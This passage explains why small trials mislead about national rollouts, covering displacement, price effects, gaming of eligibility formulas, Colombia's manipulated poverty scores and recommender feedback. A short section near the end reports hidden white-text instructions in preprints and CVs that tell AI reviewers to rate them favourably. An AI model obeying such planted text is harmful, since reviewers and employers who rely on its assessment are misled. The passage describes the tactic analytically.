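
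How hard a formula is to game could also change over time. Each formula in Kenya applied for only a week. The complex challenges lasted eight weeks in all but used different traits and formulas, so participants had little chance to get better at gaming any one of them. Under a permanent rule, they could form habits, learn from mistakes and find easier methods.

The participants also received their tasks and payments individually, so nobody had a reason to start a business selling advice on a formula that would be gone the following week. With a permanent grant of 420 euros, an adviser can work out the form once and sell the same answers to thousands of households, and the price per point may fall as more of them apply. The estimated c would then be correct for the people in the experiment but too high after a national launch. Paying the participants more would not reveal this, because advice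 becomes cheap only when many people face the same rule at once.

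## Whether a small trial predicts what happens when everyone is treated

A randomised trial can give accurate results for its participants and still mislead an office about a full rollout. One reason is that some advisers appear only when a rule applies nationally.

Other things change with scale too. Grants to half a town may change shop prices even though grants to a few families do not. Job seekers who get help may take vacancies that others would have filled. A charity that ran the pilot with its own staff may hand the programme over to a ministry. Economists have measured some of these differences by running a small trial alongside a version closer to the full programme.

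### Interference

Interference is the effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome. Let w_i be 1 if person i gets the treatment and 0 otherwise. In general, person i's outcome can depend on what everybody gets:

Y_i(w_1, w_2, …, w_n).

The usual analysis of a trial assumes that person i's outcome depends only on w_i, that person's own treatment. This no-interference assumption is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption. It is reasonable for blood-pressure pills, because one patient's pill does not lower another patient's blood pressure. If it holds and the participants are representative, the office should expect the same average outcome when it treats everyone as in the trial's treated group.

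Suppose 100 people compete for 20 vacancies and a trial coaches half of them. If 14 of the coached people and 6 of the others find work, coaching appears to raise the chance of a job from 12 to 28 per cent. But if the programme coaches all 100, there are still only 20 vacancies. The trial overstates the gain because coaching made the comparison group worse off. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* makes the general point that the effect on treated people is only part of what would happen to them if the whole market were treated.

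Prices can have the same effect as a shortage of vacancies. Wager and Xu (2020), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, take an example from the economist James Heckman and his colleagues, a subsidy for going to college. Let V(a, c) be the average value of enrolling when graduates earn a wage premium a and college costs c. A small trial of a subsidy p measures

V(a_0, c − p) − V(a_0, c),

because a few extra graduates leave the premium at its old level a_0. If every school leaver gets the subsidy, more of them graduate, the premium falls to a_p, and the effect is

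V(a_p, c − p) − V(a_0, c).

In a setting Heckman and his colleagues discussed in 1998, ignoring the fall in the premium made the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

Interference can enlarge an effect as well as shrink it. Wager and Xu point out that a subsidy for renewable energy could do more at full scale than in a trial if new renewable producers drive other producers out of the market.

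### Job seekers in France

In 2007 the French Ministry of Labour decided to try paying private agencies to find work for young graduates who had been unemployed for at least six months. A caseworker was supposed to meet each graduate weekly. An agency could earn between 1,600 and 2,100 euros per graduate, but it received three-quarters of that only if the graduate found a lasting job and kept it.

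Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, evaluated the programme by randomising twice. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent), then randomly chose which job seekers would get the offer. This let them compare people who got no offer in a participating area with people in areas that had no programme.

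Within the participating areas, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than people without one. An ordinary trial would have measured this difference. But people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no programme, so compared with those areas, the offer raised the chance of a stable job by only about 0.4 points. For fixed-term contracts of more than six months, people with an offer were 2.3 points ahead of people without one, who were 1.3 points behind people in areas with no programme, so the gain was about 1 point. Only about a third of those with an offer enrolled, so the effect on those who enrolled would be larger.

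The estimated losses are uncertain. The estimate of 1.3 could easily be due to chance, and the estimate of 2.1 is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Displacement should get worse as the share of people offered counselling rises, but Crépon and colleagues could not detect this, perhaps because they had too little data. An earlier summary by J-PAL (2011), a research network that runs randomised trials, reported that people without counselling were no worse off than people in areas without the programme.

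The pattern of losses is more persuasive, because they were larger where graduates competed mainly with other eligible graduates, and in weak labour markets. Crépon and colleagues had predicted the larger losses in weak labour markets from a model in which employers do not create enough vacancies to absorb the extra job hunting. They conclude that the gains were temporary and that the net number of jobs created was negligible compared with the cost. That conclusion allows for losses among ineligible job seekers, on whom they had no data.

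According to Crépon and colleagues, earlier research on a British programme for young unemployed people and on an online labour market found little or no displacement, while a Danish study found hints of substantial harm. These studies did not randomise how many people were treated in each market, so the markets may have differed for other reasons.

### Cash transfers that reach the neighbours

Cash grants can help people who don't receive them, because recipients spend the money locally. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one-off grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. They randomised which of 653 villages took part and varied how many villages in a neighbourhood did so. The grants came to more than 15 per cent of local output.

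Households that received no grant also spent more, local firms earned more, and prices hardly rose. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of grants raised local output by about $2.50. A trial that compared recipients with their neighbours would have understated the benefit, because the neighbours gained too.

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Kuang and Wager, 2024) cites a village-level experiment by Filmer and colleagues in the Philippines. Cash transfers there raised the price of eggs and other perishable protein, which harmed the health of children in families that were not eligible. The outcome may have differed from Kenya's because supply could not grow as easily. Eggs spoil, so a remote village cannot easily bring in more when demand rises. A grant office that counts only correct and incorrect grants would miss both the benefit in Kenya and the harm in the Philippines.

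### The same contract from a different employer

Scale can also change the treatment itself. Earlier trials run by charities had found that pupils learned more when a school got an extra teacher on a short contract. *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested this scheme while the Kenyan government was starting to hire such teachers nationwide. Of the 192 schools in the sample, a charity ran the scheme in a third, the government ran it in another third, and the rest got no extra teacher.

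The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the government's teachers, on identical contracts, had an effect of about zero. Observable differences between the two groups explained little of the gap. The evidence suggested that it arose because political and bureaucratic opposition delayed the government's scheme, and because teachers interpreted the same contract differently when the state was the employer.

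The charity's trial alone would not have predicted this, even if it had randomised more schools or corrected for prices. The office has the same problem if a small team of specialists checks the forms in its pilot and overworked local staff check them afterwards. To avoid this, it would have to let local staff run part of the pilot.

### Reactions to the trial itself

Ashenfelter (1978), in *Estimating the Effect of Training Programs on Earnings*, noticed that the earnings of American trainees had fallen in the year before their training. Suppose people who normally earn 1,000 dollars a month earn 700 just before a course and 950 after it. They earn 250 dollars a month more than in the last months before the course, but 50 less than in earlier years.

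Part of "Ashenfelter's dip" is selection, because losing a job is a reason to sign up for training. Another part may be anticipation, if people stop looking for work while they wait for a place. A lottery among applicants deals with selection, since winners and losers have the same dip. If everyone has waited in the same way, it also keeps anticipation from biasing the comparison, but the result then describes people who have been waiting.

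Anticipation causes more trouble when a programme arrives in stages. Suppose the grant office announces that northern towns will join in January and southern towns in July, and that households eventually cut their working hours by 4 per cent to stay eligible. If southern households have already cut theirs by 3 per cent by June, comparing north with south gives an effect of only 1 per cent. Keeping the southern date secret would solve this, but the office would then learn nothing about how people prepare for a programme they know is coming.

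People also react to being watched. In *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates*, Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) randomly chose whom to survey in five field studies and then looked at records of what people did. Being surveyed made people more likely to treat their drinking water or buy medical insurance in the three health studies, but had no detectable effect on borrowing in the two studies of small loans.

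A pilot with thorough audits has this problem. If the office checks the true income of every participant and they know it, few will risk a false answer. After the rollout, the office may audit only one form in fifty. The pilot would then have measured how honestly people report under audits that the office never intended to continue. The office could avoid this by telling participants only about the checks that will continue, and using tax records it already holds to measure the false answers those checks miss.

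### Randomising whole areas

The French and Kenyan studies measured effects on untreated people by varying how much of each area was treated. If areas don't affect one another, comparing fully treated areas with untreated ones gives the total effect of treating everyone in an area, including displacement and changes in local prices.

Randomising whole countries or towns makes the estimate less precise. Wager and Xu give the example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries. If it randomises by country, it has at most 100 independent observations. Suppose the grant office's ineligible share varies between towns with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 50 towns under a new rule and 50 under the old one, the standard error of the difference is 1 point, however many households live in each town. The trial could easily miss a rise of 1 point.

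The areas also have to be separate, because towns that share a labour market or a newspaper affect one another. Larger areas are more separate, but there are fewer of them. An adviser who sells answers online can sell to the whole country, so dividing it into towns cannot contain that reaction.

### Small changes around an equilibrium

Wager and Xu propose a way to learn about a whole market without dividing it or disturbing it much. Their main case is a platform that pays freelance suppliers, such as drivers, for each task. If the platform raises pay for a small group of drivers, more of them will work. Raising everyone's pay attracts fewer drivers than this small test suggests, because more drivers then share the same passengers and each gets fewer rides.

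Changing everyone's pay from one day to the next would include this feedback, but rain can change demand by more than the pay does. Wager and Xu instead vary pay between drivers on the same day, using a coin toss to decide whether driver i is offered p + ζ or p − ζ, where ζ is small. Because the increases and decreases cancel, the total number of drivers hardly changes.

Suppose the usual rate is $20 a ride and half of all drivers are working. The platform randomly offers each driver either $20.50 or $19.50, and 51 per cent work at the higher rate and 49 per cent at the lower. Offering one driver a dollar more, while other drivers' pay stays the same, therefore raises that driver's chance of working by 2 percentage points. In relative terms, a 1 per cent rise in one driver's pay raises that driver's chance of working by 0.8 per cent.

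To find the effect of raising everyone's pay, the platform has to allow for the lost rides. Suppose it knows that 1 per cent more drivers means 0.5 per cent fewer rides for each. If a general rise of 1 per cent increases the number of drivers by x per cent, expected revenue per driver goes up by only 1 − 0.5x per cent, so

x = 0.8(1 − 0.5x), which gives x ≈ 0.57.

Paying every driver a dollar more would therefore bring in about 1.4 percentage points more drivers instead of 2. Wager and Xu's general formula divides a single driver's response by one plus an interference factor, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 here. The factor is close to zero when drivers barely respond to pay, or when there are so many passengers that extra drivers don't take rides from one another.

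With 10,000 drivers, the standard error of the gap between 51 and 49 per cent would be one percentage point. With a million, it would be a tenth of a point, so a large platform can learn from very small changes. In a simulation, Wager and Xu's method varied the payment by 0.5 in either direction. It started at 30 and soon settled near the best payment, about 17. Setting one random payment for everybody each day also led to a reasonable estimate, but it cost far more because the platform had to try many bad payments.

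The method assumes that drivers affect one another only through the total supply, and that conditions on one day don't affect the next. The platform must also know how supply and demand determine the number of rides per driver. Wager and Xu think a ride-hailing company could plausibly know this about its own matching system, although it cannot know what each driver wants.

The grant office could randomise in the same way by giving each household a cut-off of 59 or 61. It would then learn how a household responds to its own cut-off while the public's general knowledge of the form stays the same. To predict the response to a national change, it would also need to know how answers spread from one applicant to the next, and it has no matching system from which to calculate that.

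### Direct and indirect effects

Munro and colleagues extend the approach to markets with several goods. They assume that one person's treatment affects another's outcome only through market prices, which the researcher can observe. The direct effect is how a person's treatment changes their own outcome at current prices. The indirect effect is how the treatment changes everyone's outcomes by changing prices. The two effects add up to the marginal policy effect, which is the change in outcomes per unit of a small increase in everyone's chance of treatment.

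Suppose, in an invented example based on the Philippine eggs, that a grant leads a family to eat three more eggs a week at the current price. For each peso the price rises, the average family eats one fewer egg and local farmers supply one more egg per family. Now suppose the share of families with a grant rises by 10 percentage points.

At the old price, the average family would want 0.3 more eggs. Each one-peso increase in price narrows the gap between demand and supply by two eggs per family, so the price rises by 0.15 pesos. The higher price reduces demand by 0.15 eggs per family, so average consumption rises by 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 eggs. The direct effect is 3 eggs per grant, the indirect effect is −1.5, and the marginal policy effect is their sum, 1.5. Families without a grant eat fewer eggs because the price is higher. If farmers couldn't produce any more eggs, the price would rise by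 0.3 pesos and average consumption would not change, just as coaching everybody for 20 vacancies creates no jobs.

Munro and colleagues prove that in a large market an ordinary randomised trial correctly estimates the direct effect, even though prices affect everyone. To estimate the indirect effect, the researcher must also know how demand, supply and outcomes respond to prices. To measure these responses, they propose giving participants random discounts or surcharges small enough to leave the market equilibrium unchanged.

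They also state that, without further assumptions, a trial in a single market cannot show the difference between treating everyone and treating no one, because the prices in those two situations may lie far from any price in the data. An office that has paid grants to 10 per cent of a market can estimate the effect of paying them to 11 per cent, but it would have to extrapolate to estimate the effect of paying them to everyone.

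A designer who runs the market can sometimes calculate the reaction instead of observing it. Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, studies auctions and matching systems that set cut-offs by a known procedure. The researcher reruns a reweighted and slightly altered version of the procedure on data from one market to see how the cut-offs would shift. But these procedures are strategy-proof, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, whereas people can gain by misreporting on the grant form.

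### Finding the best targeting rule

Offices and companies often decide whom to treat by running an A/B test, a trial that assigns two options at random. They estimate the treatment's effect for people with each set of features, then treat everyone for whom the estimate is positive. *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro, 2022) shows why this fails when people can change their features.

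In his main example, a shop decides who gets a coupon. Half its customers always buy, which earns the shop $10 without a coupon and $5 with one. The other half never buy without a coupon and buy 75 per cent of the time with one. The shop cannot see which group a customer belongs to, but the reluctant customers leave products in their online baskets for a while and the others normally pay at once.

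During an A/B test the shop gives out coupons at random, so customers have no reason to linger to get one. The shop finds that a coupon raises profit by $3.75 for each customer who lingers and lowers it by $5 for each customer who doesn't. If it gives coupons only to those who linger, it should expect 0.5 × 3.75 + 0.5 × 10, or about $6.88 per customer.

Once lingering earns a $5 coupon, some of the regular buyers linger too. Munro assumes that the trouble of doing so costs them anything from $0 to $10, spread evenly, so half of them copy the reluctant customers and profit is only $5.63. If lingerers get the coupon with probability q, a share q/2 of the regular buyers find it worth copying, and profit is

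5 + 1.875q − 1.25q².

This is highest at q = 0.75, where the shop earns $5.70.

| Rule | Chance of a coupon for those who linger | For those who don't | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random coupons | 50% | 50% | $4.69 |
| Everyone who lingers | 100% | 0% | $5.63 |
| Best rule | 75% | 0% | $5.70 |

Under the best rule, giving a coupon to a lingering customer still raises profit by $1.36 on average. The shop nevertheless withholds the coupon from a quarter of the customers who linger, because a less certain reward attracts fewer imitators. This rule is only about 1 per cent better than giving a coupon to everyone who lingers. Budgeting for the $6.88 that the A/B test predicted would be a larger mistake than giving out too many coupons.

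The shop cannot find the best rule from the test because the test contains no information about how many people would copy. Imagine a second shop with identical customers, except that lingering costs each regular buyer at least $6. Nobody there would copy for a $5 coupon, so the shop should give one to every customer who lingers. The two shops get the same A/B test results, no matter how many customers they test, but they need different rules.

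Randomising the reward is not always best. In Munro's other example, a company offers an upgrade to customers who have completed a training course. The people who take the course to get the offer are experienced users, and the company profits when they accept it. A firm cut-off works well in this case. The choice between randomising and a firm cut-off depends on whether the treatment is worthwhile for people on the verge of changing their behaviour. In the grant office, these might be ineligible families hunting for the right answers, or eligible ones who would otherwise have given up on a long form.

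Munro also tested whether a reward makes a signal less informative. He asked two waves of 316 online workers how much they liked maths and gave them an optional equation to solve. In the second wave, a correct answer earned a dollar. The share of correct answers rose from 29 to 48 per cent among those who did not like maths, and from 56 to 71 per cent among those who did. A small payment can therefore change who displays a feature. The test does not show how much a real programme would lose, because Munro assumed the benefits and losses from treating each type.

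To find the best rule, the planner has to deploy rules and let people respond to them. In each round of Munro's sequential experiment, the planner announces a rule to a new group of people, waits for them to choose their behaviour, and records the average outcome. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates how well every untried rule would do and how uncertain each estimate is. The planner next tries a rule whose estimated outcome is good or very uncertain. The average loss compared with the best rule tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, provided that outcomes vary smoothly with the rule in the way the model assumes.

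In a simulation based on the maths test, with 2,000 people per round, the method quickly found a rule close to the best. But the earlier calculations on how long to hold a policy apply to every round, so each round takes far longer than an A/B test. The method also assumes that people's reactions don't depend on earlier rules.

### Rules with many features

Each round of Munro's experiment yields only one number, the average outcome, which makes the method impractical for a rule with thousands of parameters. In *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, Chen, Chen and Li (2024) say his method cannot scale beyond one feature, and they try to learn from each person's response instead.

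Chen and colleagues start from the idea that nobody reacts to a complicated formula as a whole. A college applicant cannot change her age or her school, but she can work towards a better language score. If there are four score bands, the college's rule matters to her only through four numbers, her chance of admission in each band. Chen and colleagues therefore train a model to predict which band people will end up in, given those four chances, and use it to work out which way to adjust the rule. This way, 1,000 applicants supply 1,000 observations per round instead of one average.

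Chen and colleagues mainly consider real effort, where raising a language score also makes the applicant a better student. They assume that a college knows which features applicants can alter and that applicants know its decision rule. They accept that institutions often keep their rules private, but argue that consultants and online forums can reconstruct a rule that does not change too drastically. Their tests use synthetic and partly synthetic data, so the applicants' reactions are simulated.

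Consultants and forums can reconstruct a decision rule only after seeing many decisions made under it. Neither a small pilot nor a sequential experiment that changes the rule every round gives them enough.

### What each stage of a rollout can reveal

If the grant office expands in stages, it can match each stage to the reactions it needs to measure:

| Stage | Reactions it can reveal | Reactions that can stay hidden |
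|---|---|---|
| Lottery among individual applicants | How a household changes its work, spending and form when it knows the rule | Displacement, prices, tips that neighbours share |
| Different shares of households in randomly chosen towns | Local prices and jobs, word of mouth, effects on people without grants | National advisers and press coverage, overworked staff |
| Whole regions, run by the regular staff | Weaker checking, regional advice businesses, effects across town borders | Reactions that need a national market or a permanent rule |
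| Whole country | Everything that remains | What would have happened without the programme |

The second stage is most useful if the office widely varies the share of households that face the new form, as Crépon and colleagues did with the share treated. Suppose the ineligible share is 8 per cent in towns where nobody faces the new form, 8.5 per cent where a quarter of households do, 10 per cent where half do, 13 per cent where three-quarters do and 17 per cent where everybody does. An office that tried only the first two settings would extrapolate in a straight line and expect 10 per cent at full coverage. The actual 17 per cent exceeds its cap of 15 per cent, perhaps because an adviser can make a living only in a town where most people use the form.

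Even the 17 per cent figure applies only to a town surrounded by others that still use the old form. The office would have to treat it as an estimate of local reactions alone and leave room under the cap for national reactions, whose size it does not know.

At the national stage, no comparison group is unaffected by the new form. The office could keep the old form in a few towns, but people there would read the same newspapers and buy from the same advisers. If those advisers also help them with the old form, the ineligible share rises in both groups, and comparing the groups misses the part of the reaction they share. The office is left to compare with earlier years, and in that comparison a regional wage rise can look like gaming. To prepare, the office can audit a random sample of applicants, including refused ones, in the same way from well before the launch. A sudden cluster of false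 answers just above the cut-off would then suggest that the form caused the change, while a rise in true incomes would suggest that wages did.

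## Evidence from algorithms and eligibility rules in use

Once a rule covers a whole country, researchers often have little to study except the records it produces. They can still detect a reaction if people had an exact target and there is a record of when they learned about it. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula behind a poverty score in the late 1990s, and the scores changed soon afterwards.

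### Colombia's poverty score

The Colombian government used the score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Interviewers went door to door asking about housing, utilities, schooling and household members, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns, families scoring 47 or less qualified for the insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the data. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003.

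In the early years, many residents thought that having an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held more interviews before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, there had been no consistent jump in the number of people at the cutoff score of 47. From 1998 on, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time.

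To measure the gap, Camacho and Conover took the share of a municipality's interviews in the three points below the line, subtracted the share in the three points above it, and divided by three. For example, shares of 12 and 6 per cent would give 0.02. In the six months before an election, the gap was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been closer. There was no such relation in other months, which suggests that some politicians were lowering scores to win votes.

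The researchers also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, and the recalculated scores had the same gap at 47, so in most places someone must have changed or invented answers instead of overwriting the final score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions.

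Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a national survey from 1993. Households that own very little tend to give similar answers, which may explain part of this difference but cannot explain 45,000 identical scores in one day.

Colombia had a recession in 1999, and municipalities might also have become better at finding poor neighbourhoods. Both could lower scores in general, but they don't explain a sudden drop in numbers exactly at 47. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to household surveys from 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, and found no such drop.

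They estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of roughly 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it is much less certain than the finding that scores were manipulated. They also point out that lowering the scores of people who really needed help could have improved the programme.

The models of strategic applicants in earlier sections would have missed most of this, because they assume each household must make an effort to change its own form. An official with access to the database can change thousands of forms at once. Households also react. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey. When Colombia began a second census of the poor in 2003, the government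 changed the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Researchers often estimate a programme's effect by comparing people just on either side of a cut-off, who should be almost alike. This method fails in Colombia after 1998, because some people scored just below the cut-off of 47 only because someone had altered their answers. The comparison is more credible for the Dropout Early Warning System in Wisconsin's public schools, where teachers and pupils had little to gain by moving a score across a cut-off.

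Wisconsin's education department ran a dropout prediction system from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil in the middle grades to predict whether they would graduate from high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list with a colour next to each pupil's name, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). Green meant low risk, yellow moderate risk and red high risk.

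Wisconsin's early warning system labelled pupils by their risk of dropping out so that schools could help those at high risk. If that help led a pupil to graduate, the warning would have changed the outcome it predicted. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, looked for this effect in nearly a decade of data. The system sorted pupils accurately by risk. By comparing pupils close to the thresholds between risk categories, the researchers estimated that it may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

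The reason for the small effect is unclear, because the department didn't tell schools how to act on the scores and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Some schools may have ignored the lists, while others may have offered help that did not work. The comparison also measures only the effect of being given a different colour. If a school gave yellow and red pupils the same help, pupils on either side of the cutoff between the two colours would do equally well, even if the help was very effective.

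When the reaction to predictions is weak, a model trained on old data stays accurate. That is convenient for someone who only wants accurate predictions, but for a school it means that the warnings achieved little.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could target help just as efficiently without individual predictions, using only information about pupils' schools and districts, because inequality between these places largely determines who drops out. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school or district data would predict dropout equally reliably in a state as segregated as Wisconsin. A family would also find it harder to game a rule based on district data than one based on its own form.

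Other warning systems may have had more effect. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that such systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Those outcomes change sooner than graduation rates, and the schools may have acted on the warnings differently.

### How far a platform can move its users

A platform that ranks content can influence people even if they never try to influence its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this influence. Let z(u) be the data about person u under the platform's current algorithm, and let z_f(u) be what the data would be if the platform switched to algorithm f. Performative power is the largest average change that the platform could cause:

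P = max_f (1/n) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where n is the number of people and dist is a chosen measure of distance.

The grant office has performative power too. Suppose it has 3,000 households on file, and the distance is 1 for a household that alters its form and 0 otherwise. If 60 households alter their forms when the cut-off falls from 60 to 50, the average change is 0.02. The office's power is therefore at least 0.02, and could be higher if another rule would cause a larger change.

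In the same way, any one measured effect gives a lower bound on a platform's power, and researchers have already measured many effects of position on a page. Hardt and colleagues consider a platform with two display slots that could swap its top two items for every viewer:

- Each viewer's data are the probabilities of choosing each item, and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities.
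- That sum is at least as large as the change for the item that used to be on top.
- Averaged over all viewers, the change for the top item is the ordinary effect of position, β. Hence P ≥ β.

The last step assumes no interference between viewers. The argument also supports a tighter bound, P ≥ 2β, because each viewer's probabilities add up to 1 and a fall for one item must therefore come with an equal total rise across the others.

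Hardt and colleagues apply their bound to a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a rise of 21 per cent from the second slot's average of 0.0233. The study compared ads close to the cut-off between two positions, so using its result as a bound on the platform's power assumes that swapping other ads would have a similar effect.

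Power also depends on whether people can go elsewhere. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two firms offer the same service and neither has any power, because people leave a firm that demands more of them. People facing a monopoly will spend up to the full value of the service to satisfy its rule. A grant office is in the same position as a monopoly, so households in the earlier example would spend up to 420 euros on their scores.

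Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little power can do little better than fit a model to the data it already has. A firm with more power may gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. They stress that power is not the same as harm, so a regulator would need a further argument to show that users are worse off.

In a later experiment, *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the power of search engines directly, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged participants' search results in the background. The extension imitated a change to the search algorithm without the search company's cooperation. They estimated from tens of thousands of clicks how different arrangements affected what people chose, and related the results to the European Commission's antitrust case about Google's comparison-shopping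 service.

The extension changed what its users saw but gave website owners no reason to react. If a search engine changed its ranking for everyone, owners would rewrite their pages to regain their positions. The experiment therefore measures how users respond to a new order of results, but not how the results would change in turn.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Sometimes the algorithm is the part of the environment that reacts. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos reminding viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the app ranked these videos slightly higher for a random 10 per cent of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their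 feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second. But the first group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app at night, and 2.18 per cent more time on it overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Among users who never opened the app at night during the experiment, the two groups did not differ, as one would expect if the reminders caused the increase.

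Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what the recommender learned. The app had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little data on their interest. The reminders supplied that data, and the app then recommended more entertainment of related kinds. Its recommendations did change for weeks after the boost ended, especially in categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch.

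The pattern does not fit perfectly. The share of recommendations going to games rose the most, by nearly 4 per cent, while the share for celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5 per cent during the campaign and 0.6 per cent afterwards. Users also played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category. This could be because the recommendations improved, or because users' own tastes changed and the recommender then adapted to them.

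Luo and colleagues also estimate that actually receiving a reminder raised night-time use by about 93 per cent relative to the average for users in general, many of whom were asleep. Anyone who received a reminder because of the boost was already using the app at that hour, so the rise relative to their own normal use was probably smaller.

A grant agent that learns from all its data could have a similar problem. If the office runs a trial that pays households it would normally refuse, the agent will learn from their later forms and audits. Ending the trial won't restore the old policy unless the office keeps these records out of the agent's training data. A study that stopped collecting data on the last day of the trial would miss this lasting change in the policy.

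### Text written for a language model

Language models give people another way to influence decisions, because a model may follow instructions in the document it is evaluating. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research preprints contained hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, telling AI tools to review them favourably. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that some job applicants were hiding similar instructions in their CVs.

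Using such text is gaming in the strict sense. It takes almost no effort, and anyone can copy the text. By comparison, the Kenyan phone users had to make real calls to change what the algorithm measured.

The researchers who hid text in their preprints were also responding to a policy they only suspected, since they could not know whether a reviewer would use a language model. Some conferences forbid reviewers from using one. One researcher defended the hidden text as a way to catch reviewers who handed their work to an AI.

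These reports show that people have tried this, but not how often it changes a decision. They also cover only hidden text, the most conspicuous method. An applicant could instead rewrite a CV in the style that a model seems to score highly, and an employer could not easily tell the result from good writing.

### Telling self-caused change from outside change

Like the grant office with its rising ineligible share, a hospital may not know whether its own model has changed its data. An ageing population changes who needs treatment whether or not the hospital uses a model (Fybish and Susnjak, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2025). A system that decides which patients to see first may also change who turns up.

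Camacho and Conover could tell a reaction from outside change because they had a sharp cut-off, an approximate date when officials learned the formula, and surveys that nobody had a reason to falsify. Without such evidence, an office can look for its own influence by deliberately varying its decisions. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a method that assigns decisions in a checkerboard pattern.

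Suppose the grant office stops letting its model decide some applications. It pays applicants scoring in the 40s and refuses those in the 50s for one period, then does the reverse in the next. If applicants respond to the office's decisions, scores in the 40s should become more common when the office pays that band. A fall in wages could also push more households into the 40s, but it would do so whichever band the office was paying.

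For example, the share of applications scoring in the 40s might rise by four percentage points in periods when the office pays them and by one point in periods when it refuses them. The three-point difference would be evidence of a reaction to the office's decisions, since the outside change should affect both kinds of period equally. In the standard version of the method, each period lasts for 1,000 cases, and the researchers compare the first 100 with the last 100. A statistical test then checks whether the changes differ between the two kinds of period by more than chance would explain.

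Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on three real datasets to which they had added artificial reactions. It detected more reactions when the periods were longer, because people had more time to respond, and it often missed weak reactions when the periods were short. Depending on the settings, it produced false detections in up to 20 per cent of runs with no reaction. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this rate low, but they had set the threshold for each test at 1 per cent.

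A real office using the method would have to pay some households and refuse others for reasons unrelated to need. It could limit the harm by applying the pattern to only a few applicants, but the method would then detect fewer reactions. The main simulations used 100,000 cases, which an office with 2,000 applications a month would need more than four years to collect.

The test may also miss the reaction if applicants learn which answers put them in the 40s and keep using them after the office has switched to the 50s, because the two kinds of period will then look more alike. A positive result would show only that people react to the alternating pattern, not how many would react to the next cut-off.
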